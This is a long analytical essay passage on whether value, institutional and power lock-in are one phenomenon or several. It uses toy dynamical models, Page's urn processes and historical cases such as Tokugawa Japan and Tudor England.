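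Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would combine the two kinds of stability. Soldiers and courts would stop a general from seizing power but would let voters choose a different government.

Germany's 1949 constitution has something like this structure. A two-thirds majority in each chamber of parliament can amend most of it, but cannot abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Under its last article, the constitution will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt another one. Lawyers disagree about whether the people could use that article to give up the protected principles.

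A society that protected nothing might not stay open for long. Suppose it has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of falling into a state that nobody can leave, such as permanent tyranny. It would then have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years, and would almost certainly do so within 10,000. Finnveden and his colleagues therefore think that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever being locked in. Formation Research similarly suggests that a permanent rule against banning criticism could be a good lock-in, because people could always challenge whatever else had become stable.

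Much the same tools could protect such a rule or lock in a particular ideology. An automated army that stops every coup might also stop a justified revolution. A government that could design new voters could hold free elections and win them all, so a constitution that relied on voting would also have to limit the power to design voters.

A society might at first protect only the conditions for free discussion and leave its other values open. Finnveden and his colleagues point out that over hundreds of years, its members could become more confident in their values and less likely to change them. Those values could eventually become very stable without anyone having chosen to lock them in.

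## Fixed goals in a changing world

A society whose values can no longer change may still change in every other way. For example, two world governments could each be run by AI systems that will never give up their government's aim. One wants life to stay as it is, so it closes laboratories, bans new machines and has each generation farm exactly as the last one did. The other wants to settle as many star systems as possible, so it rebuilds its cities, economy and even its citizens' bodies whenever this would speed up expansion.

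If other aims could easily have prevailed at the start, both governments have locked-in values under the working definition. A visitor who returned after a thousand years would recognise the farmers' world but not the expanding society's. The expanding society is an example of dynamic lock-in, in which a fixed goal or rule keeps causing change in the rest of the world.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in their Forethought paper that values could stay locked in even if settlers spread too far apart to communicate, because every expedition would carry the same ones. If two branches met after developing different methods, they could settle their differences by a procedure fixed before they set out. They also cite Robin Hanson's contrasting picture, in which settlers vary and compete. Groups that cared about anything besides growth might then fall behind, and expansion could become the common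 aim without anyone having locked it in.

### Fixed points, cycles and constant quantities

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used "invariant" for something that remains true of a system while the system changes. If someone tilts a cube by 5 degrees and lets go, "its tilt is no more than 6 degrees" stays true the whole time the cube is falling back, while "its tilt is 1 degree" is true only for a moment.

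The simplest thing that can stay the same is the entire state of the system. If *T* is the rule that turns this year's state into next year's, a state *x* is a fixed point when *T*(*x*) = *x*. One of Ashby's exercises describes a law that raises wages each year by as many shillings as the price index exceeds 100. By the end of the year, the price index equals the wage at the start of it. If *w* is the wage and *p* the price index, next year's values are

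*w*′ = *w* + *p* − 100 and *p*′ = *w*

If both start at 100, they stay there forever. If both start at 110, wages climb to 120, 130 and 150, and reach 1,540 after ten years. Ashby then gives a different rule:

*w*′ = (*w* + *p*)/2 and *p*′ = (*w* − *p*)/2 + 100

This rule has the same fixed point, but wages and prices that start at 110 are within a third of a point of 100 after ten years. The farmers' world would need a rule of this kind to last, because otherwise one clever farmer could end its way of life by setting off a runaway series of inventions.

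A system can also repeat the same cycle forever. Tokugawa lords moved every year, alternating between Edo and their own domains, but anyone could predict where they would be in a decade. An economy that permanently alternates between boom and bust is a less regular example.

In other systems, a quantity stays constant while everything else varies. In another of Ashby's exercises, Charles has 30 shillings and David has 34. In each round, each man gives the other an amount equal to half of what the other has.

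| Round | Charles | David | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 34 | 64 |
| 1 | 28 | 36 | 64 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 | 64 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| 4 | 0 | 64 | 64 |

The total never changes, but Charles is ruined. Similarly, the US House of Representatives has had 435 seats since 1913, apart from a brief increase when Alaska and Hawaii became states. Over that time California has gone from 11 seats to 52, and New York from 43 to 26.

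The expanding society's state never settles down or repeats, but one part of it stays fixed. Let *g* be its aim and *n* the number of star systems it has settled, and suppose that *n* doubles every thousand years. Then

*T*(*g*, *n*) = (*g*, 2*n*)

After ten thousand years, *n* has grown from one star system to 1,024, while *g* has not changed. Someone who tracked only one of these variables would wrongly conclude either that nothing about this society was fixed or that nothing had changed.

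### Japan in 1700, 1800 and 1900

Real societies have many more parts than this, and we can reach opposite verdicts about the same century by looking at different ones.

| | 1700 | 1800 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims | Keep Japan out of foreign hands and the Tokugawa in power | The same | Keep Japan out of foreign hands, and make it rich and strong |
| Rules | Hereditary ranks, separate domains, few open ports | Nearly the same | A constitution, a parliament, open ports |
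| Rulers | The fifth shogun | The eleventh shogun | An emperor, with leading ministers from Satsuma and Chōshū |
| Technology | Hand tools and sailing boats | Much the same | Railways, telegraphs and steam warships |
| Daily life | Most families farm | Much the same | Many families still farm, but most children go to school |

Japan's rulers changed six times between 1700 and 1800, but little else changed. Over the next century nearly everything changed except one broad aim, to keep foreigners from ruling the country. The new leaders brought in foreign laws, factories and warships largely for that purpose. The narrower aim of keeping foreigners and their ideas out had ended by 1900. Even the broad aim wasn't locked in for good, since Allied forces occupied Japan in 1945.

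MacAskill writes in his Forethought essay that whether values persist matters much more than whether a particular person or regime does, so he would presumably care more about the first row of the table than the third.

### Deutsch's static and dynamic societies

The physicist David Deutsch calls a society static if it changes too slowly for its own members to notice. He accepts in *The Evolution of Culture* (2023, written in 1994) that static societies had wars, famines and new kings. But their members could expect to keep much the same morals, technology and way of life from birth to death. Eighteenth-century Japan was roughly static in this sense, although its rulers changed.

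Deutsch explains this with memes, Richard Dawkins's word for ideas that affect how people behave and can pass from one person to another. People often alter ideas as they pass them on, so a society needs a way to keep its memes the same. Censors and secret police could not do this alone, because it is very hard to suppress an idea that people like. Deutsch argues that static societies mainly rely on raising children in ways that disable their creativity, so that few new ideas occur to anyone and the police only have to deal with those few.

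He calls memes "anti-rational" if they last by disabling criticism, and "rational" if they last because people examine them and find them useful. A society can't stay static if it has many rational memes, because people who understand an idea find new uses for it. Someone who understands that a fruit is poisonous may save a child's life, but may also poison an enemy or discover that a small dose works as a medicine.

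Rational memes can last for centuries in a society that is changing fast. Isaac Newton set out his mechanics in Latin and in his own notation. Physicists have since changed the language, notation, concepts and teaching methods, and they now use the theory only as an approximation. Deutsch thinks the knowledge in it has survived these changes.

A society that is dynamic in Deutsch's sense could also keep a goal fixed. Deutsch counts a society as dynamic if its people notice change, and that change need not affect their goals. The expanding society would easily qualify, since its children would grow up with machines their grandparents had never seen.

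Deutsch would probably doubt that this could last. He accepts that some anti-rational memes, such as religion and the traditional terms of marriage, survive in modern societies. But he thinks a mixture of rational and anti-rational memes is unstable, because each kind leads people to behave in ways that hinder the spread of the other. His argument is a good reason to doubt that human scientists would leave one goal unquestioned forever. It is weaker if AI systems do the research, because their designers might be able to make them keep inventing better engines without ever questioning whether to build any.

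David Deutsch's division between static and dynamic societies may also be too sharp. He says the modern West is the only known long-lived dynamic society. The *Times Higher Education* review of *The Beginning of Infinity* asks how he would classify medieval Islamic societies and earlier Indian ones, which made discoveries in optics and mathematics centuries before the West rediscovered them. Perhaps they were dynamic in mathematics and fairly static in farming, in which case a single label for the whole society would hide that difference.

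### Whether to stop learning

A ruler who wants to preserve certain values has a reason to stop progress, because new technology can change what people value. Finnveden and his colleagues give the example of agriculture, which led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. Printing later helped Protestantism spread. If progress stopped, AI systems would also have little to learn, so their goals would have fewer occasions to drift.

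Before modern science, avoiding novelty could also be sensible for ordinary people. P2P Foundation's *Dynamic vs Static Societies* notes that they had no way to test whether a new idea was true or useful, and that tradition gave them some stability in a dangerous world.

A society that stops learning may not survive. Deutsch argues that every society meets problems it could not have predicted, and that static societies coped by letting a small privileged class think creatively. This was risky because, in his view, nearly all successful revolutions from within began with the ideas of such people. The overthrow of the shogunate fits this pattern, since samurai led it. In a passage from his 2011 book, quoted in Goodreads' *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes*, he says that plans against foreseeable disasters are "bound to fail eventually" and are no help with unforeseeable ones. Joseph Tainter,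 who studies how societies collapse, similarly compares sustainability to a game that a society can lose but never finally win, because new challenges keep coming (talk quoted in Evans 2012, *sustainability a game you can lose but cant win*).

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a stagnant society that has AGI could last for millions of years on Earth. The danger of halting technological progress therefore depends heavily on what people have already invented. For example, a world with only the technology of 1800 could do nothing about a large asteroid.

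Stopping may also be hard to undo. Ashby imagines a colony of oysters that close when they receive a danger signal but, once closed, can't receive the signal that it is safe to open, so eventually every oyster is shut. Similarly, a government that closed its observatories might never learn about the asteroid that would have persuaded it to reopen them.

The choice between stopping and continuing to learn depends on the time horizon, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one society stops learning and never changes its values, but each year has a 1 in a million chance of a disaster that destroys it. Another society keeps learning for 10,000 years, until nothing important is left to invent. During that time it faces the same yearly risk of disaster, plus a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that its values drift. After that, its values are safe from drift, and its technology cuts the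 risk of disaster to 1 in 10 million a year.

| Chance of surviving with the same values | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 10 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops learning now | 99% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Learns for 10,000 years | 90% | 81% | 33% |

Stopping is better over the first 10,000 years but much worse over a million. The result depends on how dangerous learning is. If the yearly chance of drift were 1 in 5,000, the learning society would have only a 12 per cent chance of lasting a million years with its values intact, and stopping would be better over that period too.

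An institution can also learn more safely. Finnveden and his colleagues think purely technological progress is unlikely to make AI systems' values drift, so an institution might ban risky philosophy but allow engineering. They also suggest finding the smallest change that would give a trusted AI system a needed skill, then testing the result. Copies of the system that had spent less time on the subject would have to approve each new design, which would slow research.

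### When a fixed goal needs interpreting

A goal can also change without anyone giving it up, because people have to decide what it means in new conditions. The Book of Exodus forbids Jews to kindle a fire on the Sabbath. When electric light arrived, rabbis had to decide whether switching on a lamp broke the rule. Some argued that a glowing filament counts as fire. Others objected for different reasons, such as that completing a circuit resembles building, which is also forbidden. An LED has no glowing filament, so the argument about fire doesn't clearly apply to it.

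One could object that a goal like this is never really fixed. The words stay the same, but each generation reinterprets them, and eventually the founders might not recognise the result. The expanding society would have the same problem. If it exists to spread "our people" across the galaxy, someone will have to decide whether settlers who have redesigned their bodies still count.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the difficulty arises partly because texts record so little of what their writers thought. The people who wrote the Bible, for example, didn't leave enough detail about their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about new technologies. A stored mind, such as a digital copy of a founder's brain or the AGI that enforces MacAskill's constitution, could answer such questions.

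The stored mind would still have to learn about the new world before judging it, and its old concepts might not fit. Many ancient thinkers took fire to be a basic element, but chemists now understand it as a reaction that gives off heat and light. A founder who learned this might decide that his rule had been about heat, light or burning, though he had never distinguished them. De Blanc called this kind of problem an "ontological crisis" in a 2011 paper, and Finnveden and his colleagues mention it as an especially difficult source of drift. They say that whether a change counts as drift or as a proper response to new information depends on the goal.

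Under the working definition, a goal that needs interpreting can still be locked in if a well-informed observer could predict the interpretations. Suppose twenty new questions will come up, each with two defensible answers. If the observer can predict each answer with 99 per cent confidence, she has an 82 per cent chance of getting all twenty right, so what the goal requires in practice is close to locked in. If each answer depends on something as arbitrary as which argument the stored mind hears first, she can only guess, and her chance of getting all twenty right falls to about one in a million. In that case, the practice of consulting the stored mind may be locked in even though what people have to do is not.

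Some goals leave less room for interpretation than others. It is easier to predict what "settle as many star systems as possible" will require than what "honour God" will. The farmers' government would have the least to interpret, because it would have stopped all invention.

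## One phenomenon or several?

A government that will settle new star systems forever has locked in an aim, but it may keep changing its laws and leaders. Cases like this suggest that "lock-in" is one word for several phenomena. The argument for this view is that values, institutions and power can be fixed independently, that different mechanisms hold them in place, and that they call for different evidence and remedies.

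### Eight combinations

In the table below, power counts as fixed only if the same people, family or party keep it. The real examples are features that have lasted, which doesn't prove they are locked in.

| Values | Institutions | Power | Example | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | A government of copies of Stalin that never amends the Soviet constitution | Yes, if the copies stay alike |
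| Fixed | Fixed | Open | The papacy, whose core teaching and office last while popes come from many families | Yes, if the office goes to people who share its values |
| Fixed | Open | Fixed | Immortal believers who redesign their government whenever this would serve their faith | Yes |
| Fixed | Open | Open | People designed to share one faith, whose states and rulers come and go | Unstable, unless every new state designs people in the same way |
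| Open | Fixed | Fixed | A treaty that preserves two countries' shares of military power after both have come to regret it | Unstable, unless machines enforce it |
| Open | Fixed | Open | The US Electoral College since 1804, under several parties and changing ideas about who should vote | Yes, while amendment stays very difficult |
| Open | Open | Fixed | The Chinese Communist Party since 1949, under four constitutions and both planning and markets | Unstable, because a party that can change its aims may give up power |
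| Open | Open | Open | France from 1789 to 1870, under kings, emperors and republics | Unstable, because it can turn into any of the others |

All eight combinations are possible, so fixing one feature doesn't logically require fixing another. But half of them look unstable. Power rarely lasts unless its holder wants to keep it, so power lock-in usually involves a little value lock-in. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, has kept at least the aim of staying in power through all its changes.

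The open society in the last row may be the least stable. Holden Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that societies opposed to lock-in would keep getting chances to change their minds, while a few years under a government that wanted lock-in could make it last indefinitely. His argument assumes that an open society can't protect its own openness.

How far values can be separated from institutions also depends on the culture. *Culture, Institutions, and Social Equilibria* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2025) describes a culture as a stock of ideas that people can connect in different ways. The stock changes slowly, but the connections can change much faster, as when American attitudes to gay marriage shifted within a decade. The Confucian idea of the Way, which defines virtuous conduct, is central in both mainland China and Taiwan, yet only Taiwan is a democracy.

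Under the Indian caste system, by contrast, ideas about spiritual pollution, religious duty, rank and occupation were so closely tied together that people could hardly change one alone. Suppose a culture has four ideas, each of which could support either hierarchy or equality. If each idea can change separately, there are 16 possible arrangements, but if all four have to change together, there are only two. When ideas are tied together like this, values and institutions can hardly vary independently.

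### What holds them in place

MacAskill's Forethought essay describes different mechanisms for different kinds of lock-in. People could fix their own beliefs by editing their minds, an AGI could enforce a constitution, and strong defences could preserve each group's share of territory.

But each kind of lock-in, whether of values, institutions or power, can persist for any of three reasons. Of Ord's three dystopias, which Formation Research summarises in *What is lock-in?*, one lasts because a small group enforces it, another because people can't coordinate to change it, and the third because people endorse it.

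| Why it lasts | Values | Institutions | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | A church that executes heretics | An automated army that obeys only the constitution | Secret police who arrest a dictator's rivals |
| Failure to coordinate | Gentlemen who fight duels although most of them would like the custom to end | Railways that keep a gauge because their neighbours use it | Officers who obey a hated dictator because each expects the others to |
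| Endorsement | A community that keeps its faith after long debate | A pension that voters like | A party that voters keep re-electing |

The dictator's officers have more in common with the duellists than with the voters who keep re-electing a party. The mechanisms of lock-in therefore differ about as much within each kind as between kinds. This supports the view that there are several phenomena, but not the view that they divide into value, institutional and power lock-in.

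### Page's urns

Researchers have often explained lasting arrangements by increasing returns, as Arthur did for technologies. *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (Pierson, 2000) extended this explanation to politics, where some courses of action can become almost impossible to reverse. Page objected in *Path Dependence* (2006) that people were confusing several causes with one another.

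Page separates four of them. Increasing returns means that a choice brings greater benefits the more often people make it. Self-reinforcement means that a choice creates forces or institutions that help sustain it, as when QWERTY typewriters led to schools that taught QWERTY. Positive feedback means that one person's choice benefits others who make the same choice. Lock-in means that one option has become better than any other because enough people have already chosen it. This meaning of lock-in is much narrower than the working definition, and it fits keyboards better than dictatorships.

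Page uses urns of coloured balls to show how these causes differ. In the Polya Process, an urn starts with one maroon ball, which might stand for a market institution, and one brown ball for a bureaucratic one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, so each maroon draw makes another more likely. In the Locked-out Process, each ball drawn is removed until only one remains, and that ball is then drawn every time. Page starts with ten balls of each colour, but three of each are enough to show the difference.

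| Maroon balls drawn in a row so far | Polya: chance that the next is maroon | Locked-out: chance that the next is maroon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 80% | 0% |

The Polya urn has increasing returns, but neither colour has to take over. The shares can settle at 63 per cent maroon and 37 per cent brown, or at any other division. Once an urn holds 1,000 balls, 800 of them maroon, another 1,000 draws will typically change the maroon share by only about one percentage point. Under the working definition, that share is close to locked in, although the next ball could be either colour.

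In the Locked-out urn, each maroon draw makes the next one less likely, which is the opposite of increasing returns, but the urn still always ends with a single colour. Suppose the six balls are armed factions, three royalist and three republican, and each war destroys one at random. The chance that the last faction standing is republican rises from 50 to 60 per cent after one royalist defeat, and to 75 per cent after a second. The last faction can win without becoming more popular, because its rivals have been removed. In a real war the victors might also take over the losers' soldiers, which would add increasing returns.

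Increasing returns can also occur without making the outcome depend on history. Petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper and more convenient as more people bought them. Page thinks petrol cars would nearly always have won in the United States anyway, because most Americans lived in the countryside and petrol was much easier to deliver there than electricity.

So a keyboard and a conquering faction can both become permanent, but through different processes. The urns don't match the three kinds of lock-in any better than Ord's dystopias do, though. A religion, for example, could spread by increasing returns or by killing unbelievers. MacAskill's example of the second is the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

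### Hanson's two processes

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill "mixes up two very different processes". In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and stops anyone from departing from those values. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition among many groups makes the "fittest" values the most common, and they remain so if the universe is stable.

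If those values would have won whatever happened, competition doesn't cause lock-in under the working definition, because a well-informed observer would have expected the result. Competition can cause lock-in if early events decide which values are fittest. For example, aggressive values might win if people invent weapons that favour attackers before they invent better defences, and patient values might win if the defences come first.

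Competition can also produce lock-in if it was uncertain whether competition would continue. Karnofsky imagines three equally likely futures: governments lock in whatever they choose, competition fills the galaxy with strong, productive and aggressive beings, or events stay unpredictable. If the world then settled permanently into competition, an observer could become confident about which values would be common. The event that ruled out the other two futures would count as lock-in, even though the result of permanent competition was predictable.

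MacAskill could reply that he uses the term for an outcome, and that both processes lead to it. He could add that competition may turn into a takeover. In a passage Hanson quotes, MacAskill predicts that without any restraint, the ideologies that build the greatest military power and try to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the rest.

Hanson also doubts that anything short of one AI suddenly outgrowing everyone else could freeze the world's values. MacAskill partly answers this in a later essay by describing ways to lock in values without a takeover. For example, a generation might design its successors to share its morality. This answer depends on designed values staying fixed, which Hanson doubts too.

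Hanson's practical objection is harder to answer. MacAskill considers slowing competition through international laws that would stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson fears that an authority strong enough to enforce such laws could freeze its own values, so the remedy for one process would cause the other. This is a good reason to distinguish the two processes. But both concern values, so the distinction divides value lock-in into two kinds rather than separating it from power lock-in.

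### Evidence and remedies

Researchers need different evidence for each kind of lock-in. For institutional lock-in, they can compare a constitution's text with what courts and officials do. For value lock-in, they have to infer a ruler's aims from choices that several aims might explain. For power lock-in, they need to know what would happen if somebody resisted the ruler.

The kinds of lock-in also have different remedies. Term limits remove a president, but her successor may share her views. Free debate may change people's views without weakening a general's control of the army. A single tool can also have opposite effects. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI surveillance and lie detection could help an authoritarian government find dissenters, but could also expose a group plotting a coup.

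Kinds of lock-in that need different treatments could still be one phenomenon, though. Doctors treat bacterial and viral illnesses with different drugs, but call both infections because in each case something is multiplying inside the body. Some of the same evidence is also relevant to every kind of lock-in. To judge whether a value, a law or a ruling family will last, a researcher has to ask who could change it, whether they will want to, and what would stop them.

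### The case for one phenomenon

A shared mathematical structure is one reason to treat all lock-in as a single phenomenon. Page cites what he calls the Ergodic Theorem. Suppose a society has a finite number of possible states, the chances of moving between them never change, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. Then the share of time it spends in each state in the long run doesn't depend on where it began.

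For example, suppose that each year a free society has a 0.3 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming free. In the long run, the society is free a quarter of the time.

| Years later | Chance of being free if it started free | Chance of being free if it started as a dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 25% |

The starting point can matter forever only if at least one of the theorem's conditions fails. The rulers might keep lowering their chance of losing power, or some route out might close completely. This applies equally to values, institutions and power.

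Another shared feature is exclusion, meaning that choosing one option leaves less room for others. Page argues that popularity alone doesn't explain why QWERTY dominates the market. In one of his examples, each sale of a keyboard makes that kind more useful to other people without making its rival less useful, and all five buyers end up owning both. QWERTY shuts out its rivals because somebody who owns one typewriter has little use for another and little reason to learn a second layout. Likewise, a country can have only one constitution at a time, and two people can't both have the final say over the same army. A government can hold many values, but when they conflict it has to put one of them first.

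Other writers have applied the same models to different subjects. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) extends Arthur's account of technologies to social norms for using AI, and argues that people can settle into norms that leave them collectively worse off. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, which in their model happens when mutual trust passes a threshold.

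But the fact that the same mathematics applies to different kinds of lock-in is weak evidence that they are a single phenomenon. Page's theorem also applies to the weather and to a shuffled pack of cards, and a constant hazard rate describes both the decay of radioactive atoms and the survival of empires.

Shared causes are a better argument for treating them as one phenomenon. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the concentration of power and value lock-in under separate headings, but note that the same developments can sometimes cause both. A leader with a loyal automated army and civil service would depend on far fewer supporters, which would help her take power and keep the same values in force afterwards.

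Karnofsky describes how a single cause could produce all three kinds of lock-in without a dictator. Most elected governments today want change because they are trying to improve people's lives. If technology eventually left little to improve, a government might prefer to keep everything as it was, including its values, its laws and itself. These would still be distinct effects, and reversing one might not reverse the others.

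### From power to values, and back

One kind of lock-in can also help to bring about another. Power can shape institutions and, through them, values, as it did in sixteenth-century England. As MacAskill recounts, Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. But she died in 1558, after five years as queen, and her half-sister Elizabeth outlawed the Mass and penalised people who missed Anglican services. Elizabeth reigned for 44 years. By her death, most English people had grown up with Protestant services, and the country was largely Protestant.

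Something similar could happen on a larger scale after AGI. MacAskill suggests that a group that had secured its power could lock in particular laws. Those laws could require designers to give every new mind the official values.

The link from institutions to values is the most likely to fail, because people can obey a law without believing in it. Some English Catholics kept their faith in private for generations while Catholic worship was illegal. If we count only the values of powerful people, fewer people have to be convinced, but the link can still fail. Soviet schools taught communism for some seventy years, yet Gorbachev, who was educated in them, ended the Communist Party's monopoly on power. The link would be much stronger if institutions could design people's values.

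England also provides an example in the other direction. Under the Stuart kings, the prevailing view was that God had appointed the king to rule. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the rival idea of popular sovereignty took hold quickly in parts of the population from the mid-seventeenth century. Its supporters appealed to the same Bible and old English traditions as the kings. After James II lost the throne in 1688, a new settlement limited the crown and strengthened Parliament. The Whigs, the party most closely associated with that settlement, dominated government from 1714 to 1760.

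The link from institutions to power is the weakest here. Rules can assign power to people who lack the money or organisation to use it, as happens in a captured democracy. The Whigs owed their long rule to land and patronage as well as the settlement. The link from values to institutions is also uncertain, since Acemoglu and Robinson think economic change and violent upheaval helped the new idea to spread. Neither English chain amounted to lock-in, but both show how one kind could lead to another.

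Culture and institutions can influence each other at the same time. Bisin and Verdier (2024), in *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, model how the culture of elites and of civil society changes together with the institutions that divide power between them. Culture and institutions can strengthen or dampen each other's effects.

Feedback between values and institutions can amplify a change or dampen it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a change of 1 unit in a society's values shifts its institutions by 0.5, and each unit of change in institutions shifts values by another 0.5 in the same direction. The first round of feedback adds 0.25 to the change in values, each later round adds a quarter as much as the one before, and the total comes to about 1.33. If institutions instead push values in the opposite direction with the same strength, the total is 0.8. If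 each round were as large as the one before, the change would keep growing, much as false confidence does in the model by Qiu and colleagues.

In an earlier paper, *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (2017), Bisin and Verdier found that when culture and institutions evolve together, their starting point may permanently affect where they end up, or they may oscillate. Holding one feature fixed can therefore make another less stable. For example, a government that keeps enforcing a law people no longer believe in may provoke a revolt that ends its rule.

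### Three verdicts

In every case of lock-in, the range of possible outcomes narrows and stays narrow, so lock-in could be called a single phenomenon. But we learn very little about any particular case from that. Someone who learns only that "lock-in has happened" in a country can't tell whether to expect the same laws, the same ruler or the same religion in a century.

Another possibility is that the three kinds of lock-in are loosely related and tend to occur together. Acemoglu and Robinson offer some support for this in *Nonmodernization, Power-Culture Trajectories, and the Dynamics of Political Institutions*, where they argue that power and culture together lead societies onto three self-reinforcing paths. On one, the state dominates society; on another, social norms keep the state weak; on the third, state and society hold each other in check. If they are right, societies cluster around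 some of the possible combinations of power and culture.

Suppose value lock-in, institutional lock-in and power lock-in each have a 20 per cent chance of happening. The overall chance of lock-in still depends on whether they occur together.

| | At least one happens | All three happen |
|---|---|---|
| If they are independent | 49% | 0.8% |
| If they always occur together | 20% | 20% |

Value, institutional and power lock-in are probably partly separate phenomena, and how separate they are could change. The technology that would make each kind easier could also make them less dependent on one another. For example, a constitution enforced by machines could outlast the values of everyone living under it.

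The third option is to replace the label with a description of what is fixed, for how long, against what, and where. The word "lock-in" has spread widely. *Expert Assessment* applies it to infrastructure, institutions, habits of thought, carbon emissions and even regulators' narrow focus on AI's direct environmental effects. *Why do we need social singularity?* lists sunk costs, organisational routines and coordination among its many possible causes. "Path dependence" has had a similar history. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* criticises the way some writers use the phrase to mean only that history matters, while others use it for institutions that can hardly change.

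Hanson's two processes are a good test of the longer description. Suppose a ruler and a competitive struggle each fix the same values across the whole galaxy for a million years. The word "lock-in" alone doesn't distinguish these cases, which match in what is fixed, for how long and where, but differ in what the values are protected against. The ruler's values are safe from rivals, but the ruler could still have a change of mind. Under competition, the values would survive any one group's change of mind because other groups would take its place, but a world government that ended the competition could change them.

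This kind of description leaves out how one lock-in may cause another, which is the main reason to discuss values, institutions and power together. The loose family is therefore the best account of how the three are related, though the longer description is better for stating what has happened in a particular case. MacAskill's doubts about the term are justified when people treat one kind of lock-in as proof of the others, because a party that has held power for a century may still change its views on nearly everything else.
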